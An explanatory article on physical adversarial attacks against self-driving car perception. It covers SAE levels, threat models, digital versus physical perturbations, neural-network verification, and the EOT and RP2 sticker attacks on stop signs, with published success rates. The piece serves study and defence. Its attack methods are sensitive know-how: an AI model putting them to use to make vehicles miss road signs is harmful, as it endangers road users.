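# Physical adversarial attacks on self-driving cars and why they cannot be tested exhaustively

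## How a car perceives the road and how an attacker can mislead it

A physical adversarial attack on a self-driving car is a deliberate change to the road environment, such as a few stickers on a stop sign, that makes the car's perception software give a wrong output. The attacker does not need to touch the car. The attack exploits neural networks, the trained mathematical functions that turn camera images into labels such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian".

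Adversarial attacks were shown to work on image files before they were used against cars. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a change people could hardly see was enough to make a network misclassify an image. Within a few years, researchers were altering real objects. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning how one team put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, the traffic-sign reader of a car in real driving conditions. Opinion on how much these attacks matter has changed. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for autonomous driving. The earliest,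 from 2017, argued that nobody needed to worry about such attacks on object detection in vehicles.

### What "self-driving" covers

People use "self-driving" loosely. The usual scale is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard that runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the system steers, controls speed or does both, but the human is still the driver. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes this as "You drive, you monitor". At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the complete driving task while it is on. A Level 3 system can ask a person to take over, a Level 4 system never needs a person to do so but works only under limited conditions, and a Level 5 system would work everywhere. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on these levels,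 draws the main line between Level 2, where you are driving even with your feet off the pedals, and Level 3, where you are not driving even if you are in the driver's seat.

The SAE level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car. SAE excludes automatic emergency braking from its scale because the system intervenes only for a moment, though NHTSA's chart lists it under Level 0.

The effect of a successful attack depends on the car's level of automation. Sign reading is already common as driver assistance. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that at least 13 of the 15 leading car brands in the United States use windscreen cameras for it. If stickers hide a stop sign from such a system, an attentive driver loses a reminder, but in a Level 4 taxi there may be nobody to notice the missed sign. The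 level of automation also affects how researchers can test attacks. They can buy a car with driver assistance and park it in front of a doctored sign. NHTSA says consumers cannot yet buy automated driving systems, so research on higher levels mostly relies on open-source driving software and simulators.

### One stop sign, from light to brakes

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) assembled a representative chain of software for a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph.

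The camera records light from the sign as a frame, a grid of pixels with numbers for their colours. A neural network called an object detector proposes boxes in the frame. For each box, it calculates a confidence that the box holds an object and a probability for each class of object. The software reports a stop sign only when the confidence and the stop-sign probability both pass set thresholds. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) explains that an attacker can hide the sign by pushing either value below its threshold.

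Detectors miss even an unaltered sign if it is far enough away. Wang and Luo's team filmed a sign from 45 m down to 4 m and ran several detectors on the video. YOLO v3, a widely used detector, detected the sign in every frame within 20 m and in 80.1% of frames between 20 and 25 m. Its predecessor, YOLO v2, detected it in 31.3% of frames between 15 and 20 m and in none beyond 20 m.

A tracker joins the detections from successive frames into a single object with a position, so one frame alone does not stop the car. The tracker in this chain uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where the sign should be in the next frame and corrects the prediction with the new detection. If the detector misses the sign for a few frames, a tracker can keep estimating its position, though typically for less than three seconds. A planner from Baidu's Apollo driving platform then computes a path and a speed that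 bring the car to rest at the stop line. A controller sets the braking from the gap between planned and actual speed, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing. As the car slows, the camera records the next frame from a new position, and the cycle repeats.

At 30 mph the car covers 13.4 m each second, and its braking distance is around 15 m. If the detector first finds the sign at 25 m, the software has 10 m, or about three quarters of a second, before the car must start braking. A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers roughly 22 frames in that time, and an attacker most needs to disrupt detection in those frames.

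Many vehicles carry other sensors besides cameras. Chi, Msahli and colleagues compare them in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*. Lidar scans the surroundings with a laser and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections, which gives the distance, size and shape of objects. It works in bright light but performs poorly in rain, snow and fog, and it is expensive. Millimetre-wave radar measures distance out to about 200 m and works well in rain and snow. Cameras perform poorly in low light and don't measure distance directly, but they record colour and fine texture, which are decisive for recognising a stop sign. Lidar can confirm that a flat plate stands at the roadside, and this ability helps against fake obstacles with no solid body, but it is much less useful for reading the sign.

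Not every car has this redundancy. Waymo combines cameras with lidar, while Tesla relies on cameras. Cars also differ in whether they split driving into separate modules. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry-grade systems overwhelmingly did so, and that end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands, served only for demonstrations. That is now out of date, as *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri of literature up to May 2025, describes an industry trend towards end-to-end designs. These designs may have no separate "stop sign" output to inspect, so a tester has to judge the attack by what the vehicle does.

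### What makes a perturbation adversarial

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen by an attacker, that makes a trained model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses $x$ for a natural input, such as a picture of a panda, and $\tilde x$ for a version so close to $x$ that a person would see the same picture, but for which the network gives a wrong answer. The perturbation is the difference $\delta = \tilde x - x$.

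Mud, rust, snow and a bullet hole also change what the camera records, and they too can cause errors. What separates them from an attack is how the change comes about. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". Let $f$ be the network, $y$ the correct label, $D$ the distribution of dirt and weather that signs meet in practice, and $S$ the set of changes open to the attacker. Someone worried about dirt wants to know

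$$\Pr_{\delta \sim D}\,[\,f(x+\delta) \neq y\,],$$

the chance that an ordinary disturbance causes an error. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y),$$

where $L$ measures how wrong the output is. The two quantities can come far apart. A detector might handle 9,999 dirty signs out of 10,000 and still fail on a pattern that dirt would practically never form. Nor are such patterns a quirk of one network. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same perturbation could also fool a second network, trained on a different part of the data.

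Work on image files conventionally keeps $\delta$ small, but this convention suits physical attacks poorly. A poster that covers a whole sign is a large change. Attackers outdoors care more about keeping the object from looking suspicious to people, and Chi and colleagues mention patches that look like stains and objects that look like traffic cones. A thief who removes a stop sign also creates a hazard, but this is not an adversarial perturbation, because the detector is correct when it reports no sign.

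### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Any claim that an attack works, or that a defence stops it, depends on a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, and an appearing attack makes the system detect an object that is not there. Stickers that make the detector classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign do both. These attacks can cause a collision or a traffic violation. They can also make a car stop for an object that does not exist and block the road, which Shen and colleagues list as a separate goal.

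Attackers vary more in how much they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's inner workings and calculate how each small change to the input would affect its error. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access. Sources disagree about where black-box ends. NIST still counts an attack as black-box when the attacker can send images to the model and read its confidence scores, whereas Shen and colleagues call attacks that need those scores grey-box. By their count, 66.7% of published attacks were white-box, 24.1% grey-box and 9.3% black-box, so most of the early evidence comes from attacks that require more knowledge than a vandal with a printer would have. NIST defends white-box tests as a way to examine a system against worst-case adversaries, which seems right, but it means a high white-box success rate is weak evidence about actual roads.

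An attacker without access to a car's model can use a transfer attack, designing the perturbation on a model of their own that they know fully and then using it on the car's different model. Wang and Xie's team chose this threat model for production cars because manufacturers keep their software closed and nobody has an effective general method for reconstructing it. An attacker can make up for some of the missing access by buying the same sensors or the same car and practising on them.

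The attacker's means are often modest. Chi and colleagues assume someone who can place objects, paste paper and arrange lighting. The most common tool is the adversarial patch, a perturbation confined to one region, usually printed and placed on or near an object. Other attacks change an object's position or its shape, for instance with a 3D printer. In one attack from Shen and colleagues' survey, a drone held a board in the air so that a lidar detector missed the vehicle ahead.

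Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has the intended effect. Interpreting the rate requires knowing what counted as a trial. Wang and Luo's team used two measures, the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign and the share of simulated runs in which the car crossed the stop line. Wang and Xie's team counted combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and vehicle model. In the earlier example of a car approaching at 30 mph, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames still leaves about two correct detections in the last 22 frames, and whether two are enough to stop the car depends on the tracker and the planner. An error in one model's output is a component-level effect, and a resulting error in the vehicle's behavior is a system-level effect.

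### Before or after the camera

The attacker can act at two points along the path from the sign to the network. A digital perturbation changes the pixel values after the camera has taken the image. A physical perturbation changes the object or its surroundings before the sensor records them. If $s$ is the scene, $v$ the viewing conditions (distance, angle, light, weather, the properties of the camera) and $c$ the process that turns scene and conditions into an image, then the network computes

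$$f(c(s,v)+\delta) \quad\text{under a digital perturbation,}$$

$$f(c(a(s),v)) \quad\text{under a physical one,}$$

where $a$ is the alteration to the scene. In the digital case the attacker controls the exact numbers that enter the network. In the physical case the attacker picks $a$ once, walks away, and has no say over $v$, which differs in every frame and for every passing car. Printing adds its own distortion, since inks do not reproduce every colour on a screen.

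Altering pixels in a moving car also requires more access than altering a sign, which an attacker only has to reach. To change the pixels, the attacker has to get between the camera and the network, for example with malicious software on the vehicle's computer. For this reason, Shen and colleagues left purely digital attacks out of their survey unless the work describing them gave a reason to think they were feasible against a vehicle.

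Some attacks are hard to classify. Shining a laser into the lens or sticking a translucent film on it acts before the image exists, but on the sensor rather than the scene, and Shen and colleagues class these as sensor attacks. *A comprehensive survey of physical adversarial vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places simulator-based attacks between the real world and the digital one. That is reasonable, because the researcher alters a virtual object before a virtual camera records it, but the attack involves no printer, sunlight or real lens.

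### Between safety and security

Safety engineering deals with accidental failures, such as a corroded connector, a wet sensor, or a detector that fails in combined low sun and rain. Engineers can estimate how often such failures happen, weigh them by the harm they do, and decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Security engineering deals with attackers, who deliberately search for the weakest point. Past frequency is a poor guide to the risk of an attack, because one that nobody has ever carried out can become common soon after someone publishes it.

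The doctored stop sign belongs fully to neither discipline. The camera records the sign accurately, the network computes the function that training produced, and the brakes work, so a search for faults finds none. The attacker has also not broken into the car's systems, so there is no stolen password or altered code to find. NIST's taxonomy covers the area between the two disciplines. It excludes failures that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, and leaves attacks on the computing platform to traditional cybersecurity.

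The usual remedies are also poorly suited to these attacks. More training data from dirty and snow-covered signs should make accidental errors less likely, but it does not necessarily remove the worst case an attacker would search for. A security team can often fix a hole in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines, but here the weakness lies in the trained function as a whole. NIST notes that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences. We can treat mud on different signs as independent, but not attacks, because an attacker can print a working pattern a hundred times and every car with the same network may respond to it in the same way. The harm, a car that does not stop, is still a safety matter, but its likelihood depends on somebody's decision. Nobody can measure that probability, so automotive security assessment rates how feasible an attack is instead.

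## Digital perturbations and what an exhaustive test of them means

An exhaustive test covers every member of a stated set of inputs, either by trying each member or by proving something about the whole set. The set must be stated first, which is easy for digital perturbations because the usual set contains every image within a fixed distance of a given image.

### The set of nearby images

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole level from 0 to 255. A 32 by 32 image therefore has 3,072 numbers. If an attacker changes the $i$-th number by $\delta_i$, the size of the whole perturbation in the L-p norm is

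$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows, the largest single change makes up more and more of the total, and in the limit nothing else counts:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

Under this L-infinity norm, the set of permitted images around an image $x$ is

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{\,\tilde x : |\tilde x_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

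The attacker may change every number in the image, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Papers often rescale the levels to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 levels appears as 8/255.

The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8 levels gives a faint grain, with an L-infinity size of 8 and an L-2 size of about 443. Changing a single number by 200 levels gives one coloured dot, with a size of 200 in both norms. The dot is the larger perturbation in L-infinity but the smaller one in L-2, so a test of every image within a limit on one norm may miss images within a limit on the other.

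The tester wants to know whether the network labels every image in $B_\epsilon(x)$ correctly. This property is called local robustness, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes it as the most widely studied property in the field. If it is proved, the network has certified robustness for that set.

### Why nobody can try every image

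Suppose the limit is 8 levels in each direction. Each number can then take 17 values (the original, 8 above and 8 below), ignoring the few numbers so close to 0 or 255 that they have less room. The 32 by 32 image has

$$17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$$

variants. One pixel alone has $17^3 = 4{,}913$. A computer that checked a billion images a second would finish all the variants of four pixels in about a week and those of five pixels in about 90 years, and the image has 1,024 pixels. Tightening the limit to a single level each way still leaves around $10^{1466}$ variants.

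Trying every digital perturbation is as infeasible as trying every physical one, so digital perturbations can be tested exhaustively only by the other method the definition allows.

### How a proof covers the whole set

We can prove that $2x+1$ is positive for every $x$ between 0 and 1 without trying each value, because the smallest $x$, 0, gives the smallest result, 1. Neural network verification applies the same kind of reasoning to a trained network. The software uses the network's weights and either proves that the output stays correct for every image in the set or returns a counterexample, an image in the set for which the output is wrong.

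A very small network is enough to show how this works. Take an image with only two numbers, $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 3$, and let each vary by up to 1. The network has two neurons of the common ReLU type, which output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$a = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad b = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 8), \qquad y = a - b + 1.$$

The network reports a stop sign when $y$ is above zero. For the original image $a=2$, $b=0$ and $y=3$.

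Bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single values. Here $x_1$ lies between 4 and 6 and $x_2$ between 2 and 4, so $a$ lies between 0 and 4 and $b$ between 0 and 2. Combining the smallest $a$ with the largest $b$ gives $y \ge 0 - 2 + 1 = -1$. This bound is true but doesn't prove that $y$ stays positive. It is also too pessimistic, because it treats $a$ and $b$ as independent when both depend on $x_1$. No image can give both $a=0$, which requires $x_1=4$, and $b=2$, which requires $x_1=6$.

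Better methods keep track of the inputs. Over the permitted range, $b$ never rises above the straight line $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2-8)+1$, and $a$ is simply $x_1-x_2$ because that difference is never negative. Substituting both gives

$$y \;\ge\; \tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac32 x_2 + 4,$$

which is lowest at $x_1=4$, $x_2=4$, where it equals 0. The bound has improved from $-1$ to 0 and still falls just short.

The remaining step is to split the problem in two at the point where neuron $b$ switches on.

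- If $x_1+x_2 \le 8$, then $b=0$ and $y = a+1$, which is at least 1.
- If $x_1+x_2 \ge 8$, then $y = (x_1-x_2)-(x_1+x_2-8)+1 = 9-2x_2$, which is also at least 1, because $x_2$ is at most 4.

Every permitted image falls into one of these cases, so $y$ is always at least 1 and the network classifies them all as stop signs. The proof takes two short calculations and covers the nine whole-number images and every fractional value between them.

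Branch and bound alternates between computing bounds and splitting whatever remains unresolved. A verifier that can keep splitting is complete, meaning that with unlimited time it always finds a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier stops after computing the bounds and may return "unknown".

Exact verification can take impractically long because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce about a million. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that exact verification is NP-hard. No known method for NP-hard problems avoids very steep growth in running time in the worst case. One benchmark in the field's annual competition shows why verification is this hard. Its designer turned 3-SAT problems, a famously hard kind of logic puzzle, into small ReLU networks, so that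 finding a counterexample amounts to solving the puzzle. A verifier that was always fast would therefore also solve those puzzles quickly.

### Why a strong attack is not a proof

Most published robustness results come from attacks, which require much less computation than proofs. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method in 2014. It calculates whether raising or lowering each number increases the network's error, then moves every number by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it.

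Now let both numbers in the example vary by up to 2. At the original image, neuron $b$ is exactly at its threshold, which common software treats as off, so $y$ falls when $x_1$ goes down and $x_2$ goes up. The one-step attack therefore lands on $x_1=3$, $x_2=5$, where $y=1$ and the sign is still recognised. Smaller steps in the same direction also stall at $y=1$, because both neurons switch off and the slope becomes zero. Both attacks miss the failure at $x_1=5$, $x_2=5$, which is also in the set and gives $y=-1$. Restarting from a few dozen random points would probably find a failure, since failing images fill about 9% of this square, but with 3,072 numbers the failing region can be far too small to hit by chance.

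The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN created this situation deliberately in a benchmark it proposed, a set of 60 problems, some with counterexamples designed to be hard for attacks such as PGD to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. A baseline tool that searched with PGD found none of the counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN, which had the highest overall score in the competition, found 45.

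An attack can also give a misleading measure of a real detector's robustness, because the score depends on the attack as much as on the detector. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran digital attacks on two driving tasks. Auto-PGD, a refined form of PGD, did the most damage to the distance estimates of openpilot, a driver-assistance system on sale to the public: within 20 m the average error reached 34.45 m, against 18.34 m for the one-step method and 0.30 m for random noise. On stop signs the order reversed, and the detector's accuracy score was 95.09% under Auto-PGD, 72.65% under the one-step method and 70.49% under random noise. A tester who had run only Auto-PGD, supposedly the strongest attack, would have concluded that the stop-sign detector was nearly immune. Random noise should not do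 more damage than an optimised attack of the same size, so Auto-PGD was probably badly suited to this task or the noise was larger.

One failing image is enough to prove that a network can fail, because anyone can run it through the network again, but a thousand attacks that find nothing don't prove that no such image exists. The same asymmetry applies to physical trials.

### How large a network can be verified, and at what cost

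The competition gives the best public picture of what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. Eleven entered in 2026. The organisers ran each tool on a rented cloud machine, typically with one graphics processor. Whoever proposed a benchmark chose the time limit for each of its problems, and the organisers capped the total. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, though its success rate varied widely.

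| Task | Parameters in the network | Numbers in the input | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
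| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A large network with a tiny input set can be easier to verify than a small network with a large one. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel vary, so the last row doesn't prove that network size no longer matters. The transformers had only two or three layers and a perturbation limit of one level (1/255), yet more than a third of their problems remained undecided after 100 seconds each. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 problems, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known failures, so the benchmark could hardly expose a false proof.

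The traffic-sign row matters most for driving. These networks restrict their weights to +1 and −1 to save computing power, and the largest classified 96% of German test signs correctly. With $\epsilon$ ranging from 1 to 15 and up to eight minutes per problem, no tool proved any of the 45 problems, though 36 of them had a counterexample and so could not be proved. Results were better for a detector, a cut-down version of YOLO v2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of its 72 problems, each requiring that at least one box still detect the object.

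Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. For one such network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 photographs, Ladner and colleagues list 57.19% accuracy on unaltered images and 35.49% certified accuracy at 8/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a proof that covers every variant within the limit. So for roughly 3,500 of 10,000 photographs, a computer covered all $10^{3780}$ variants, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph. A network trained for the smaller limit of 2/255 reached 83.54% accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. Of 60,000 such checks across six networks, 2,994 ran out of time, and those alone took about 35 days of machine time.

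A proof can also be wrong because the software that produced it is flawed. In 2026 the organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so it can classify an image very close to the boundary differently from what the verifier proved. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

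### One image at a time

Even a flawless proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of a single image. In the approach to a stop sign described earlier, the software receives about 22 frames before it must brake. At 100 seconds a frame, verifying one recorded approach would take about 37 minutes, and a different car in different light would record 22 other images. A certified accuracy of 35% is therefore a statistic about a sample of photographs, even though each result in the sample is proved.

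This limit does not apply to the aircraft networks because their input is five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, and a verifier can check whole ranges of those numbers at once. Nobody can write a comparable formula for "all images that contain a stop sign". Sets based on distance leave out changes that any driver would consider trivial, such as moving the sign sideways by a few pixels. One competition benchmark covers camera movement, but only within limits such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

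Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, chose a different set for a driving task. They argue that a ball wide enough to include a night-time image would also include images that no camera could produce. Working in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, at night or in low sun, and then verified every blend between the two images:

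$$x(s) = x^{\text{clear}} + s\,(x^{\text{cond}} - x^{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The verifier handles one unknown number instead of thousands. On a simulated urban road, it covered 133 viewpoints in minutes on one graphics processor. The paper compares this with the $10^{133}$ combinations that ten strengths at each viewpoint would produce. That comparison overstates the verifier's advantage, because the proof treats each viewpoint separately and 1,330 images would sample the same strengths. Unlike those images, the proof also covers the strengths in between. A network whose worst case lay at an intermediate strength would have passed a check of only the rendered conditions.

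The networks were small, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons. Each was trained to imitate a larger network that the team never verified, since bound propagation takes more computation as networks grow. Depth also made verification harder, as deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with the same number of neurons. Ghalan and colleagues write that automotive validation "has barely begun to adopt" formal verification.

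### Harder compared with what

Production driving networks are not currently verified exhaustively even against digital perturbations, so a sceptic can fairly object to singling out physical attacks as the exception. It would be wrong to claim that digital testing is complete and physical testing is not.

The set of digitally perturbed images, $B_\epsilon(x)$, has an exact mathematical description. A tester can quickly check whether any image file belongs to it, so a proof about every member has a definite meaning. A verifier may still run out of time, but a faster machine, a tighter bound or a network trained to be easier to verify can shorten the computation. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) emphasises that viewing conditions alter a physical perturbation before it reaches the network. A tester would therefore need a mathematical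 description of those conditions before trying to prove anything about every physical perturbation.

Digital trials are also fast and repeatable. A graphics processor can run a model on large batches of altered images without anyone printing a sticker or closing a road. The same image file, model weights and software give the same output apart from small rounding differences between machines, so a second laboratory can confirm a reported failure in seconds.

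## Physical perturbations and the conditions they must survive

Printing, weather and the camera lens all change how an adversarial sticker on a road sign appears to the network, and the viewing distance and angle change with every frame. One fixed pattern has to work under all of these conditions.

### What the camera records

Let $o$ be the surface of an object and $\delta$ the pattern that the attacker adds to it. Under viewing conditions $v$, the camera records

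$$x(v) = c(o+\delta,\; v),$$

where $c$ is the process that forms the image. Besides distance, light and the camera, $v$ covers the printer's colour errors, which come between the attacker's design and the recorded pixels. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write the same relation as $\mathcal{A}(x,p,\tau)$, with a photograph $x$, a patch $p$, and $\tau$ for scale, rotation, viewpoint and illumination.

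A single $\delta$ has to work for every $v$, and distance alone makes this hard. A US stop sign is about 76 cm wide. In the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it spans 152 pixels at 5 m but 30 at 25 m. A stripe 2 cm wide covers four pixels at 5 m. At 25 m it covers less than one and blends into its surroundings, so an attack that depends on it fails at that distance even though it works up close.

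For any one set of conditions, image formation is fairly simple. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treat each pixel of a rendered object as a weighted sum of points on its surface plus a constant:

$$x(v) = R_v(o+\delta) + b_v.$$

$R_v$ holds the weights and $b_v$ holds the background. A white-box attacker can therefore work back from the network's error to calculate which change to the surface would increase that error, but doesn't know which conditions will occur.

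### Optimising for the average

The digital attacker maximises the error $L(f(x+\delta),y)$ over a permitted set $S$. If we replace $x+\delta$ with the recorded image $c(o+\delta,v)$, the error depends on $v$, which the attacker cannot set. Athalye and colleagues' solution, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is to choose a probability distribution $V$ over viewing conditions and maximise the average error under it:

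$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\big[\,L(f(c(o+\delta,v)),\,y)\,\big].$$

In the version that the team ran, the attacker wants one particular wrong label $y^*$, and a penalty on visible change replaces the fixed limit $S$:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\big[\log P(y^*\mid c(o+\delta,v)) \;-\; \lambda\, d\big(c(o+\delta,v),\,c(o,v)\big)\big].$$

The first term is large when the network gives the wrong label a high probability. The second measures how different the altered object looks from the original under the same conditions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. Nobody can compute the average over every possible condition, so the software estimates it from a random sample and draws new conditions as it runs. For three-dimensional objects, the team used 40 rendered views at each step, at least eight of them new.

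A sign with room for two stickers can illustrate the effect of averaging. The attacker can set the stickers' brightness, $p_1$ and $p_2$, anywhere from −1 to 1, where 0 means no change. Up close, the camera resolves both stickers, and the detector's stop-sign score is $1-2p_1+\tfrac12 p_2$. From farther away, the stickers blur together, and the score is $1-p_1-p_2$. The detector reports a sign whenever the score is above zero, so it detects the unaltered sign at both distances.

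An attacker who optimises only for the close view picks $p_1=1$, $p_2=-1$. This lowers the close score to −1.5, but from further off the two stickers cancel out and the score is still 1. The average of the two scores is $\tfrac12(2-3p_1-\tfrac12 p_2)$, which is lowest at $p_1=p_2=1$, where the close score is −0.5 and the distant score is −1. This pattern is weaker up close than the first, but it hides the sign at both distances. A low average does not guarantee this, since the first pattern also averages below zero (−0.25) and the detector still finds the sign from further off.

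Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation. They altered 1,000 photographs and checked each under 1,000 random combinations of scale, rotation, brightness, noise and position. On average, an image classifier chose the attacker's label in 96.4% of the checks. For 200 textured three-dimensional objects the average was 83.4%, with large differences between objects. They then 3D-printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in ten.

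These figures depend on the choice of $V$. The simulated camera could be on any side of the turtle, but its distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. When a car approaches a sign from 25 m to 5 m, the distance changes by a factor of five. Athalye and colleagues point out that EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution, and that a wider distribution generally needs a larger perturbation, which is usually more visible.

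### Stickers that pass for graffiti

An attacker can alter a road sign but not the trees behind it, and only in colours that a printer can produce. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built both limits into an attack called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It minimises

$$\lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big).$$

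$M$ is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that erases the pattern everywhere except in chosen areas of the sign. The team shaped these areas like graffiti, so that people would see ordinary vandalism. The first term keeps the change inside the mask small. NPS is the non-printability score,

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|,$$

where $R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern and $P$ the set the printer can produce. When a colour matches a printable one exactly, one factor in its product is zero and so is its penalty.

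The last term is an average over conditions, as in EOT. $J$ measures how far the network's output is from the label the attacker wants, and $T_i$ moves and turns the pattern to fit the sign in photograph $x_i$. Many of these photographs showed real signs at different distances, angles and light levels. The team also altered images by computer, but expected these changes alone to miss some physical effects.

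These are early results, and the targets were two small sign classifiers rather than driving systems. In the laboratory, the team photographed signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at 5 to 40 feet. One set of black and white stickers made the first classifier, trained on US signs, read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 positions. Stickers imitating the words LOVE and HATE succeeded from ten. For the drive-by test, the team mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The first set of stickers succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. Against the second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, a similar design succeeded from 12 of the 15 laboratory positions and in 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

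In all of these tests, the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before passing it to the classifier. When they used partly random crops instead, the stickers produced the intended wrong label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. They produced some wrong label, intended or not, 90% of the time on the first and 100% on the second.

### The dispute over distance and angle

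The first versions of both attacks appeared in July 2017. That month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's motion would defeat such attacks. A moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles, so a pattern that works from one distance and angle prevents detection in only a few frames, and a majority vote over recent frames still finds the sign.

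To test this, they altered photographs of stop signs with three existing methods that each optimise for a single image. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, where a small print looks about as big as a real sign a few metres away. With one method, the YOLO detector found the altered prints 45% as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 m, but 96% as often at 1.5 m. The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others.

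The experiment was weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection at that distance. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack needlessly targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign. One pattern, designed against a classifier, worked better from further away, with relative detection falling from 70% at 0.5 m to 23% at 1.5 m. They thought this was probably because it was coarser than the others. Each pattern works best at certain distances, and the team ended by asking whether anyone could make one that worked at most distances.

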